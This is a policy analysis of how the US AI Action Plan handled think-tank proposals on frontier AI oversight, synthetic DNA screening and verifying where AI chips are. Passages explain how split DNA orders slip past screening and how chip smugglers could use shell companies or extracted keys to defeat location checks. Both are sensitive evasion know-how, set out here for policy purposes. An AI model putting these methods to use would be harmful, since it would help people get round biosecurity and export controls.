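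The administration can attach conditions to contracts quickly, because it decides what it buys. But a developer can avoid the conditions by giving up government business. Van Beek suggested a similar bargain for electricity, in which AI companies would get privileged access to the power grid only if they could prove they were protecting their technology from foreign theft.

IAPS proposed very few requirements. It wanted a single government contact to arrange voluntary tests, and guidance to help companies invite outsiders to look for flaws, which could include rules protecting good-faith testers from legal liability. Its only proposed reporting requirement was for cloud providers, not model developers, to tell the Commerce Department about their sales to Chinese customers.

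The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, wanted NIST to continue its voluntary standards. It was stricter about the government's own use of AI, asking agencies to notify people affected by high-risk systems and let them appeal. For private companies, CDT relied on existing law. It wanted the FTC to use its power over unfair or deceptive business practices against companies that sell AI unfit for its purpose or mislead customers about what it can do.

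Groups that believed AI could cause human extinction also asked for different things. In a summary of its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute emphasized government capacity, American technological leadership, coordination with China and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. It argued that these steps were worthwhile whatever one thinks of the extinction risk. ControlAI, which shared the fear of extinction, proposed a licensing system.

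### The case against new duties

Groups that favor light regulation, such as R Street and the Abundance Institute, had reason to resist most of these proposals. Alliance for the Future's *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025) calls "permissionless" AI development key to the country's economy and security in the title of its opening argument. Permissionless development, the opposite of licensing, means a company can build and release a product without asking the government first.

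Existing law supports part of this position. Fraud is illegal whether or not the seller uses AI, and agencies that regulate medicine or finance can already act when a use of AI breaks their rules. FAI argued that the biggest regulatory barriers to using AI are mostly old rules not written for it. If so, new AI rules would add to regulatory costs that are already too high.

There is also a good argument that compulsory audits would be premature. IAPS described the science of evaluating AI as "still in its infancy" and not yet rigorous enough to assess new capabilities accurately. Audits would have to rely on today's tests, so a developer could pass and still release a dangerous model, or fail because the test was poor. Officials might also be slow to replace a test once the law required it.

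Opponents also fear that early rules would protect the companies already in the lead. A large developer can spread the cost of lawyers and compliance staff over billions of dollars in sales, but a start-up can't. This objection is strongest against ControlAI's application license, because even a small company building a product on someone else's model would have to apply. Automatic approval would reduce that burden. The objection is weaker against audits of frontier developers, because few start-ups can afford to train frontier models, so a well-chosen threshold would exempt most start-ups.

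The main weakness of relying on existing law is that it mostly deals with harm after it happens, or with products already on sale. It may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally. Officials can't act on a danger they don't know about, so one of the more deregulatory groups asked for compulsory disclosure.

### FAI's middle position

Samuel Hammond's submission for FAI proposed combining deregulation with close monitoring of the leading AI developers. FAI called for stronger monitoring requirements than IAPS did.

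FAI proposed restoring part of the Biden order that Trump had revoked. That part had required companies developing potentially dangerous models to give information to the government, and it identified those models by amount of computing power. FAI wanted to identify them by their capabilities instead. AISI and the national laboratories would develop tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and only companies whose models significantly advanced the state of the art would have to disclose information.

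This approach would spare harmless models that use a lot of computing power. But a developer can estimate computing power before training, whereas it often learns what a model can do only after training and testing it. FAI's rule would also cover companies that intended to build such a model, so they would have to predict its capabilities to know whether the rule applied.

FAI also wanted an AI Operations Center, coordinated by a senior member of the National Security Council staff, to follow developments around the clock. The center would get current information from companies through the Defense Production Act, which gives the president broad powers over industry for national defense. Section 705 of the act lets the government demand information, so companies couldn't simply decline.

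The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI* also called for stronger reporting requirements for frontier developers. Unlike licensing, reporting requirements leave developers free to build and release their models. The government would learn about a danger but would need separate authority to act on it.

### What the plan did

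The plan adopted none of the compulsory measures, but it did create the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to circulate information about AI security threats among critical infrastructure sectors. The Department of Homeland Security is to lead the center with CAISI and the national cyber director. Banking and other industries already have similar centers, which members use to warn each other about cyberattacks.

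FAI welcomed the center as a way to get prompt incident reports from the leading AI companies. The plan's wording is narrower, since it concerns security threats and doesn't require any company to contribute. Hammond seemed aware of the gap, writing in the same response that the top developers had been good about sharing information voluntarily, but that their ability to omit or delay it "shouldn't even be an option".

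Under the plan, the government would also add AI to the playbooks federal agencies follow after a cyberattack, and NIST would work with industry so that incident-response teams have standards and tools for AI systems. These steps would prepare people to respond once they know about an incident, but wouldn't require a developer to disclose one.

| Proposal | Asked by | What the plan contains | Grade |
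|---|---|---|---|
| Licenses from a new federal regulator | ControlAI | A drive to remove rules that hinder AI | Contradicted |
| Compulsory off-switches | Van Beek | Nothing | Left out |
| Compulsory third-party audits | Center for AI Policy | Nothing | Left out |
| Compulsory disclosure by frontier developers | FAI, Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Nothing | Left out |
| Compulsory incident reports | Van Beek | The AI-ISAC, with no duty to report | Weakened |
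| A voluntary channel for reporting dangerous AI behavior | ARI | The AI-ISAC, limited to security threats | Weakened |
| A program to share cyber threat information | IAPS | The AI-ISAC | Adopted |
| Whistleblower protection | ARI, Van Beek | Nothing | Left out |
| Weapons safeguards as a condition of federal contracts | ARI | Nothing | Left out |
| FTC action against sellers of unfit or misleading AI | CDT | A review of FTC cases that may burden AI | Contradicted |

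The plan used federal contracts to influence developers, as ARI had suggested, but for a different purpose. The government is to buy frontier language models only from developers that keep them objective and free of "top-down ideological bias". The administration was therefore willing to set conditions on how companies build their models, and could have added weapons safeguards to the same contracts.

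The plan's treatment of the FTC goes against the spirit of CDT's request. The agency is to review investigations begun under Biden to make sure their theories of liability don't "unduly burden AI innovation", and to consider changing or canceling past orders and settlements. In December 2025 the FTC canceled its order against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of helping users produce fake reviews, and cited the plan as one of its reasons. The FTC can still pursue companies that lie about their AI, so the plan doesn't rule out everything CDT wanted.

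### Pressure on state laws

Because developers faced no new federal duties, state laws became more important. Three weeks before the plan's release, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The plan's approach is milder than a moratorium. Agencies that award AI-related funding are to consider a state's regulatory climate, and limit funding if the state's rules could make it less effective. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is to examine whether state AI rules interfere with its work.

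The plan says the government shouldn't interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", but it doesn't define a prudent law or a burdensome one. A state considering an audit requirement couldn't tell from the text whether it would lose funding. FAI considered the funding limit a reasonable way to discourage a patchwork of state rules.

Alliance for the Future went further in its October 2025 comments to OSTP on regulatory barriers, asking for one national framework to replace state laws that it said created "compliance traps". A company that sells the same model across the country may face conflicting definitions and deadlines. But a national framework can replace state rules with federal duties or with almost none, and a safety group could accept the first but strongly oppose the second.

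In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which expanded the plan's funding threat into a broader campaign against state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. A president can't repeal state laws by executive order, so the administration's 2026 legislative framework asked Congress for a national standard that would override burdensome state rules.

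### What has come back

California had already made some of the rejected proposals binding. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Van Beek had proposed 72 hours. The act also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. This is close to what ARI wanted, but the protection applies only under California law.

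In Executive Order 14365, Trump told the FCC to begin considering a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. FAI also wanted to require companies to disclose information, but its aim was to help security officials follow the most capable models. In Trump's order, a federal standard is mainly a way to displace state ones.

Outside audits came up again in a White House accord that Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord.

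The accord is closer than the plan to what the Center for AI Policy requested, because outsiders would examine the companies' work. But it is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. A company that dropped its auditor would face only embarrassment and perhaps anger from the White House. Developers that didn't sign the accord have made no such promise.

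## Screening of synthetic DNA and other biosecurity proposals

The White House plan put no new duties on AI developers, but it would require any institution with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that check their orders and customers, and the government would enforce this. Biosecurity groups had asked for something similar, and the plan is stricter than their submissions in one respect. The government did not issue the detailed policy until November 2026, and that policy still doesn't cover customers without federal funding.

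### How a company screens an order

Laboratories buy custom DNA and RNA from companies that build the molecules to match the customer's sequence. Researchers use these molecules to develop vaccines, medicines and crops, but the same service could supply part of a dangerous virus. *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment* (Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby, 2025), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's submission, describes how a Guardian journalist bought a small fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier in 2006. The fragment couldn't have produced a virus, but the purchase showed gaps in the supplier's checks.

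To screen an order for synthetic nucleic acids, the supplier compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* explains that if something looks worrying, the supplier asks about the customer's institution and the intended use. The supplier then fills, delays or rejects the order. It might therefore send a virologist with a documented vaccine project a sequence that it would not send to a stranger with no laboratory.

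The sequence check takes some judgment, because a gene from a dangerous organism can be harmless by itself. Under the 2024 federal framework, suppliers could exempt sequences with no known risk and choose their own screening software, according to guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). Suppliers can therefore reach different decisions about the same order. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* calls screening against lists "uneven across industry" and expects it to miss more AI-designed agents over time. Lists work for threats that resemble something already on them, but AI may help people design sequences that do the same harm and look unfamiliar.

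A careful supplier can also miss a split order, in which a customer divides a dangerous sequence among several companies so that each sees only a fragment, which may look harmless. Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* proposed a shared database for reports of possible split orders and other suspicious behavior, run by an outside body that NIST would choose or accredit. Suppliers would submit reports but couldn't see each other's orders, which would protect customers' privacy. The guide said Congress would probably have to pay for the database.

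Screening appeals to people who worry about AI because it doesn't depend on controlling any particular model. Someone who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot still needs physical material. It is less certain how much such advice helps. AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. But in a 2025 laboratory study with novices, language models often gave incorrect advice, according to an analysis by SecureBio and RAND that Homeland Security News Wire summarized. The models in that study are now old, so it is weak evidence of what today's systems could do for a beginner. Screening would be useful even if AI made no difference, because people could misuse synthetic DNA before chatbots existed.

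### What the groups asked for

The Johns Hopkins Center made four recommendations:

- AISI or its equivalent should develop ways to test AI models for biosecurity risks, and eventually standards.
- The government should invest in high-quality data and computing power for AI and biosecurity.
- The administration should "preserve and reaffirm" the 2024 screening framework.
- It should pay for education and training that combine AI and biology.

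The Center's main concern about testing was priorities. It wanted AISI to begin with capabilities that could lead to a mass-casualty event. Its experts had identified seven of these at a meeting the previous summer, including help in designing viruses that evade immunity. AISI would turn them into a ready-made set of tests, which outside evaluators could run for developers. AI companies without biologists on staff had told the Center they didn't know which biological threats to look for, so they could run dozens of expensive tests and still miss the worst danger.

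The set would also have to cover specialized biological models, which scientists train on data such as genetic sequences. The Center pointed out that testers can't question these models as they would a chatbot, because the models don't produce ordinary language. It also wanted guidance extending the government's existing oversight of risky biological research to work done on computers.

The Center's request about screening was mainly for certainty about the rules. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), issued under Biden, set out what suppliers should check, and agencies then required grant-funded scientists to use suppliers who attested to following it. Scientists had until April 26, 2025, to comply. But Trump revoked the executive order behind the requirement in January, and suppliers kept asking the Center whether the framework still applied. The Center suggested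 that the government confirm that it did, extend the deadline by a couple of months, and ask suppliers and laboratories what guidance they needed.

The Center also argued that screening is good for business, because American DNA companies that screen are market leaders. This is weak evidence, since large companies can more easily afford to screen. Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, argued instead that a supplier may win a sale by skipping screening, which costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. His argument is the better case for a compulsory rule, because most suppliers would screen anyway if it paid for itself.

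*Response to RFI*, NTI's submission by Carter and Teran, also had four priorities. The first was to strengthen the screening framework and update it every two years. The second was to "elevate" AISI, partly because the institute could bring virologists and molecular biologists together with companies that lacked them. The third was research on safeguards for biological AI models and for AI agents working in laboratories. NTI worried that such agents might pursue scientific goals in unsafe ways even if nobody intended harm. The fourth was for the United States to lead international work on AI safety and DNA screening, because suppliers abroad might not screen and a pathogen made abroad could reach Americans.

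IAPS proposed classified tests for biological risks but made no recommendation on DNA screening. It also wanted a White House council that could quickly assemble experts when an unexpected AI threat appeared, and agency leads to coordinate the response when tests found a dangerous capability. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had wanted weapons safeguards as a condition of some federal contracts. It addressed screening separately in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), a memo dated two weeks before the plan. In the memo, ARI argued that screening should cover customers who receive no federal money, which neither the Center nor NTI had explicitly asked for in March.

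### The plan's three actions

The plan's last section, on biosecurity, contains three policy actions. In the first, the White House calls for all institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers and synthesis tools with "robust" sequence screening and customer checks. The government is to create ways to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

The proposal to require screening of synthetic DNA counts as adopted. In her guide, Hopkins called it one of the Center's main recommendations for the plan, which is true of the screening requirement but not of the enforcement. The Center had asked the administration to preserve a framework under which suppliers certified themselves. The plan's enforcement is stronger than self-certification, which an unscrupulous supplier can satisfy by signing a form.

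The second action has OSTP bring government and industry together to develop a way for suppliers to share data about "potentially fraudulent or malicious customers". Hopkins welcomed it as an answer to split orders and called it one of the Center's main recommendations for the update to the screening framework, but the Center didn't recommend it for the plan. The submissions from the Center, NTI and IAPS don't mention split orders. The action goes beyond all three, so this report doesn't grade it against them.

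The plan may also do less about split orders than Hopkins hoped, because it addresses suspicious customers rather than fragments that fit together. A warning that a customer used a false name would help other suppliers, but a customer with a real laboratory and a clean record might never prompt one. Catching that person would require someone to compare the sequences, which the plan doesn't mention. It also sets no deadline and provides no money.

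The third action, the only bullet that appears twice in the plan, calls for CAISI and its partners to build and update security-related AI evaluations. The Center had asked for biological tests that would prioritize the worst outcomes and lead to biosecurity standards. The plan weakened this request by including the tests but not the priorities or the standards. Hopkins praised the action but spent most of her comment urging CAISI to concentrate on pandemics, which suggests she didn't think the wording ensured that it would.

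### What Executive Order 14292 had already ordered

Trump had ordered much of the first action before the plan came out. On May 5, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research. It directed agencies to revise or replace the 2024 framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a web page from ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency. Hopkins noted that the order already included both the link to federal funding and the enforcement. The order set a deadline of August 1, 2025, for the new framework.

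The plan added little to the screening requirement, though its wording is broader. The 2024 framework applied to recipients of federal money for life-science research, whereas the plan covers every institution with federal funding for "scientific research". Read literally, that would include a private institute that bought DNA with its own money and whose only federal grant was for physics. The broader wording may just be loose drafting, since the policy the government eventually issued went back to life-science funding.

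The data-sharing action is the clearest addition. The plan also made DNA screening part of AI policy again. Biden had introduced the funding requirement through an order on AI, whereas Trump's May order treated it as part of biological research policy. Hopkins thought it important that the plan recognized screening as a defense against AI-enabled threats. That recognition could help biosecurity groups get a hearing from officials who work on AI, although it doesn't change what suppliers have to do.

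The plan was narrower than the order in that its biosecurity section did not request legislation. In its memo, ARI summarized the order's requirements, which included legislative proposals within 180 days, and argued that screening should also cover customers outside the federal grant system. Only Congress can readily impose such a rule on a private laboratory buying from a private company.

### What the plan weakened or left out

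| Proposal | Asked by | What the plan contains | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening as a condition of federal research money | Johns Hopkins Center, NTI | A requirement with enforcement | Adopted |
| Confirmation that the 2024 framework still applied | Johns Hopkins Center | Nothing | Left out |
| An update of the framework every two years | NTI | Nothing | Left out |
| Screening for customers without federal money | ARI, in its July memo | Nothing | Left out |
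| Biological tests and standards, worst risks first | Johns Hopkins Center | General national-security evaluations | Weakened |
| Safeguards for biological AI models and laboratory agents | NTI | Nothing specific to biology | Left out |
| Better data and more computing power | Johns Hopkins Center | Quality standards for biological data, and a continued NAIRR pilot | Weakened |
| Training that combines AI and biology | Johns Hopkins Center | Recruitment of leading AI researchers | Weakened |
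| Limits on access to dangerous biological data | Johns Hopkins Center, in general terms | Controlled access to restricted federal data, without singling out dangerous biology | Left out |
| International promotion of screening | NTI | A sentence on working with allies, but no policy action | Weakened |
| American leadership on AI safety abroad | NTI | Advocacy for governance that promotes innovation | Left out |

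The plan tells CAISI to test frontier models but doesn't mention specialized biological models, an omission that could become serious. Hopkins argued that frontier models mainly increase the number of people who could make a known weapon, while some biological models could help make a more dangerous one, such as a pathogen that existing vaccines don't stop. This difference is shrinking because general models can now operate biological ones.

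Size is a poor guide to which biological models need testing. Evo 2, the largest when Hopkins wrote, took about 2.25 × 10^24 operations to train, less than a quarter of the threshold at which ControlAI wanted developers to need a license. Hopkins thought only a very small number of biological models deserved CAISI's attention, and suggested choosing them by factors such as their training data and how easily they work with other models. CSIS also wanted CAISI to test biological design tools, including non-commercial ones, which often come from universities. The plan allows CAISI to do this but doesn't specifically assign it, and a small team with many other assignments may not get to it.

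The Center asked for much more on dangerous data in its guide than in its submission. In March it had only advised the administration to balance public access to biological data against the risk of misuse. In the guide, Hopkins wanted CAISI to identify datasets that could enable a pandemic, and to make limits on access a condition of federal grants and government-funded computing. She was responding partly to the plan's support for creating new biological data. For the proposed program to sequence life on federal lands, she suggested leaving out potential pandemic pathogens or restricting access to their data. Access could depend on how sensitive the data was, with some open to everyone and some reserved for users whose identity the operator had checked.

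She raised similar concerns about the automated laboratories that the plan supports. Scientists can run experiments in these laboratories remotely, and the operators may have limited means of checking what is in the samples customers ship to them. Hopkins wanted operators to verify customers and samples and keep records of experiments. She also proposed narrow export controls on the most dangerous biological datasets and models, and standards for such data before the government encouraged wide use of open-weight biological models. These were reasonable additions, but the Center hadn't yet proposed most of them when the plan was written, so the administration can't be said to have rejected them.

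NTI's hope for American leadership on AI safety conflicted with the administration's distrust of international bodies. In the plan, the White House complained that too many of these bodies' efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" or had come under Chinese influence. It was more supportive of cooperation on DNA screening, calling it "essential" to work with allies on international adoption once American tools and enforcement had matured. In practice, extending screening to foreign suppliers would have to wait for a domestic policy that was about to fall behind schedule.

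### The policy of November 2026

The government had not released a new framework by the end of August 2025. In September 2026, ASPR still said on its page that the government would post one when it was available. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes the future of screening after the May order as "uncertain". The Center had asked for clarity in March 2025 to avoid this sort of situation.

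The old framework's own timetable added to the confusion. A stricter standard, due on October 13, 2026, would require suppliers to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. That would help with unfamiliar AI-designed sequences, but it is much harder than looking for a match. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that officials had promised guidance before the deadline but hadn't issued it by October 2.

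The White House finally published the replacement on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. Under the 2026 National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. Benchtop synthesizers are machines that make DNA inside the laboratory, so their owners don't need to order it from a company. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main requirements:

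- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, with a system that NIST has verified. The 2024 framework had started with stretches of 200.
- They must verify customers, report orders that raise concerns and keep records for at least eight years.
- A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified system hasn't authorized, apart from limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked.
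- Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

The penalties fulfill the plan's promise to stop relying on attestation. The government can also use the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding it, so universities have a strong reason to check what their researchers buy. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers' defenses by trying to get past them. This should make suppliers more consistent than when each could choose its own method.

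Phie Jacobs reported on the policy for *Science*, and 王 (2026) summarized the report in Chinese in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but pointed out that NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the funding. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder, but found some key wording vague and expected a great deal of work for institutions' biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it covers only new benchtop machines. Manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back the ones already in laboratories, but the policy doesn't require them to.

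The government is phasing in the requirements, which take full effect in October 2027, more than two years after the plan. It will review the policy at least every four years, though NTI had asked for a review every two. Four years is a long interval for a policy meant partly to keep up with AI, but NIST can presumably update its list of sequences sooner.

The new policy seems to have done less about split orders. Esvelt warned that someone could still spread an order among several suppliers. NTI's account describes reports from screening systems to authorities such as the FBI, but no arrangement for suppliers to share data about customers. The reports could reveal a pattern if more than one fragment raised concern, but they won't help if every fragment looks harmless, which is the situation a shared database is supposed to address. The plan's second action therefore appears unfinished.

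### Customers without federal money

A company that sells only to privately funded laboratories can ignore the new policy. The White House wrote that agencies should carry it out in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI found no means of enforcing this. The policy may still influence private sales, because a supplier that screens orders from universities might find it simpler to screen every order, as Esvelt hoped. But a supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for screening. A person planning harm would have good reason to look for such a supplier.

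In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a bill to close this gap, which he is leading with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by DNA suppliers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. It would also create a site at NIST for testing biosecurity tools, and have the executive branch identify gaps in the government's biosecurity powers and begin fixing those it can under current law. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* also mentions a narrower, bipartisan House bill.

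Mandatory screening of synthetic DNA has unusually broad support. In June, researchers, technologists and former White House officials signed an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), asking Congress to act in its current session. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AI companies give up little by supporting such a law, since the work falls mainly on DNA suppliers. But major American suppliers have also endorsed rules for the whole market, because those that screen orders now bear a cost that their competitors can avoid.

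Industry support carries a risk of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists this as an obstacle, along with gridlock in Congress. As with AI licenses, costly rules could favor established companies. Independent testing by NIST would help prevent this, provided Congress funds it.

By mid-November 2026 Congress had not passed a law. NTI was asking the sponsors of S. 3741 and a House bill, H.R. 10197, to combine the two bills and aim for passage early in the next Congress. It wanted the law to cover every supplier and reseller selling to American or foreign customers, and to require the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year. California legislators were considering a similar requirement in Assembly Bill 1864. Gammack welcomed the effort but preferred a national standard,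 because customers could get around one state's rules by ordering from another.

Foreign suppliers would remain a problem even under a national law. ChinaTalk says China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers and suggests discussing screening in the AI talks between Washington and Beijing. Hopkins argues that if suppliers have to screen to sell in the United States, many abroad may adopt the practice to keep their American customers. That would give the government some influence without a treaty, but none over foreign suppliers that don't sell to Americans.

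## Verifying where AI chips are

Chip smugglers can evade export controls by splitting a large order among several buyers. IFP, IAPS and FAI all suggested using chips that can show roughly where they are after export, and IFP wanted to reward chipmakers for adding the feature. The plan called for agencies to explore the idea but offered no reward and created no obligation. By then the administration had dropped the export rule that IFP had hoped to amend.

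### How small orders add up

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a company in another country can buy the chips and secretly send them on to China. In its submission, FAI wrote that China, Singapore, Taiwan and Malaysia together accounted for just under half of Nvidia's revenue. That figure shows how much trade passes through a region where FAI believed shell companies and smuggling rings were operating, but it doesn't measure smuggling, because many of the sales were legal.

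The Biden administration tried to close this route in January 2025 with the AI diffusion rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* explains that the rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies faced few limits, and countries in the bottom tier couldn't buy any chips. A company in the middle tier could buy up to 1,700 Nvidia H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, without a license, and these didn't count toward its country's limit.

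The allowance came from an exception called Low Processing Performance (LPP). *New BIS License Type C75*, a government notice to exporters, gives the limit as 26.9 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of chip speed used in export rules, per buyer per calendar year. An H100 counts for roughly 15,800 units, which gives the figure of 1,700. Buyers of faster chips would get fewer of them but about the same computing power. According to JD Supra, the exception also restricted where buyers could be located and headquartered, so a Chinese company would have needed a front company elsewhere.

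IFP pointed out that smugglers could easily register dozens of shell companies online in countries like Malaysia and Singapore and have each one order the full 1,700 chips allowed per year. Sixty companies could order 102,000 chips, about as many as the largest data centers under construction at the time would hold. Thirty companies could get the same number by ordering once in December and again in January.

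The exception would have permitted such a scheme, but it would be harder to carry out in practice. H100s have typically sold for $25,000 or more, so each shell company would need over $40 million. The exception also excluded sales through distributors, so manufacturers would have received very large orders directly from dozens of unfamiliar customers. A careful seller would be suspicious, but under the exception the government would have had no chance to review each order in advance.

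### How response time limits a chip's location

Officials can send someone to check that a chip is still where the buyer said it would be. But FAI counted only two regional inspection officers for China and one for the rest of Southeast Asia. FAI and IAPS were interested in a remote check called delay-based location verification, which relies on the time signals take to travel.

The check starts when a trusted server in a known place sends the chip a signed message, or challenge, containing a new random number. The chip confirms that the message is genuine, signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware, and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance. The server measures how long the exchange took.

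Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The response time covers a journey in both directions, so the chip can't be farther away than:

distance = 200 km × response time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a buyer says its chips are in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a server in Singapore gets an answer from one of them in 4 milliseconds. The signal took at most 2 milliseconds each way, and signals travel through fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the chip is within 400 kilometers of Singapore. It can't be in Shenzhen, China, about 2,600 kilometers away, because a signal would need at least 26 milliseconds to get there and back. A smuggler could use a faster radio link, but radio waves travel at about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so the chip would still have to be within 600 kilometers.

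The chip needs some time to sign its answer, and cables rarely run in a straight line. These delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. A smuggler can add more delay but can't remove the time a signal needs to travel, so a fast answer is strong evidence that the chip is nearby.

A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to reply could be in Shenzhen, or in Johor with a poor connection. The server also has to be fairly close to the chip's declared location, because a server in California could never get a reply from Malaysia fast enough to rule out China.

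Using many servers can narrow down a chip's location. FAI's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) describes a system in which a chip contacts a dozen or more servers and the operator estimates its position from the delays. The median error is about 60 miles, which FAI considers precise enough to identify the country almost every time. But half the errors are larger, so it might be hard to tell that a data center in northern Vietnam is not in China. A smuggler could also distort the estimate by delaying some replies more than others. A maximum distance calculated from the delay to a single nearby server is less precise but harder to fake.

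A small team of software engineers had already built a prototype of the method in a few weeks, using off-the-shelf software, and tried it on an H100. FAI took this as evidence that the method was cheap and feasible. The test is good evidence that the method works on a chip whose owner cooperates, but it doesn't show how well the method would work against a well-funded smuggler or across thousands of data centers.

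Even a perfect location check would leave several things unknown:

- It doesn't show who is using the chip. Chinese companies can rent computing power from data centers in other countries, and the chips there would pass every check.
- It doesn't show where a chip is if someone has switched it off or disconnected it. Officials would know only that it hadn't answered.
- It doesn't prove anything if someone has extracted the secret key, because another machine could then answer from an approved location. IFP warned that leading chips were very vulnerable to invasive physical attacks and wanted research on tamper-resistant hardware.

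FAI acknowledged that software or firmware checks are easier to fool than checks built into hardware, but argued that they would still deter large operations, which would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. It also hoped that a firmware update could add location checks to Nvidia chips already abroad. That would work for honest owners, but a smuggler who controls a chip has good reason not to install the update.

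### IFP's conditional controls

IFP thought the government had been responding to smuggling too bluntly. When officials discovered a gap, they extended the restrictions to more chips or countries. This costs American companies sales and encourages foreign customers to find other suppliers or design American parts out of their products. IFP proposed that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) make new restrictions conditional, tightening the rules for ordinary chips but exempting chips with features that make smuggling or misuse harder.

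IFP wanted to start with the LPP exception. BIS would list suspected smuggling hotspots as "Restricted LPP Destinations" and substantially lower the number of ordinary chips each company there could buy. A company could still buy up to 1,700 chips, but any above the lower limit would need location features or something similar. BIS might also require sellers to check who their customers were.

IFP didn't say how low the new limit should be. If it were 100 chips, a smuggler would need 1,000 shell companies instead of 60 to get 100,000 chips without the location feature. A legitimate buyer could get more than 100 by accepting the feature. Chipmakers would have a commercial reason to develop it, and BIS could lower the limit under its existing powers.

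BIS would have to decide which features were good enough. If it accepted a mechanism that smugglers could easily fool, each shell company could go back to ordering 1,700 chips. The reward also has to be worth more to chipmakers than the feature costs, so it only works if the ordinary limit is strict.

IFP suggested that BIS could later reward other features, such as metering, which would detect rule violations without revealing a customer's sensitive data. BIS could also reward selling chips in fixed sets with slow connections to chips outside the set, so that a buyer couldn't easily combine several sets to train a large model. IFP also mentioned offline licensing, which could enforce restrictions on a chip's location or user.

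IFP wanted all these mechanisms to protect privacy, resist tampering, and contain no insecure "back doors" or "kill switches". A back door is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. A location check can easily meet this condition because it only needs a signed answer, but offline licensing is harder to reconcile with it. A chip that stops working when its license expires may not have a remote kill switch, but a foreign government could still reasonably worry about losing the use of its chips.

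### What IAPS and FAI asked for

IAPS and FAI were less ready to put location verification into the export rules. Both asked for a feasibility study of the delay-based method and for a central BIS registry of chips. The registry would matter as much as the location check, since officials can't tell that a chip has moved unless they know where it should be.

IAPS wanted NIST to work with industry on security features that could help with enforcement. It also proposed a pilot registry. It argued that better technology could let companies sell to riskier destinations, such as the Middle East, with less danger of chips reaching China. IFP's reasoning was similar, but IAPS didn't propose a specific reward.

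FAI suggested testing location verification as a condition for exporting chips to countries it suspected of facilitating smuggling, and named Singapore and Malaysia. It opposed this requirement for chips sold to American users. Exempting those chips would spare American companies the cost of verification, but smugglers could buy them in the United States and ship them abroad.

Both groups also wanted better enforcement by people. IAPS proposed a task force of BIS, intelligence officials and the departments of Justice, State and Homeland Security. Intelligence agencies would map smuggling networks for BIS. FAI wanted to certify chip distributors that used approved shipping companies, which would report suspicious buyers. IAPS, FAI and IFP all proposed paying whistleblowers from the fines in smuggling cases. An employee who knows that a data center is a front could expose a scheme that a location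 check would miss.

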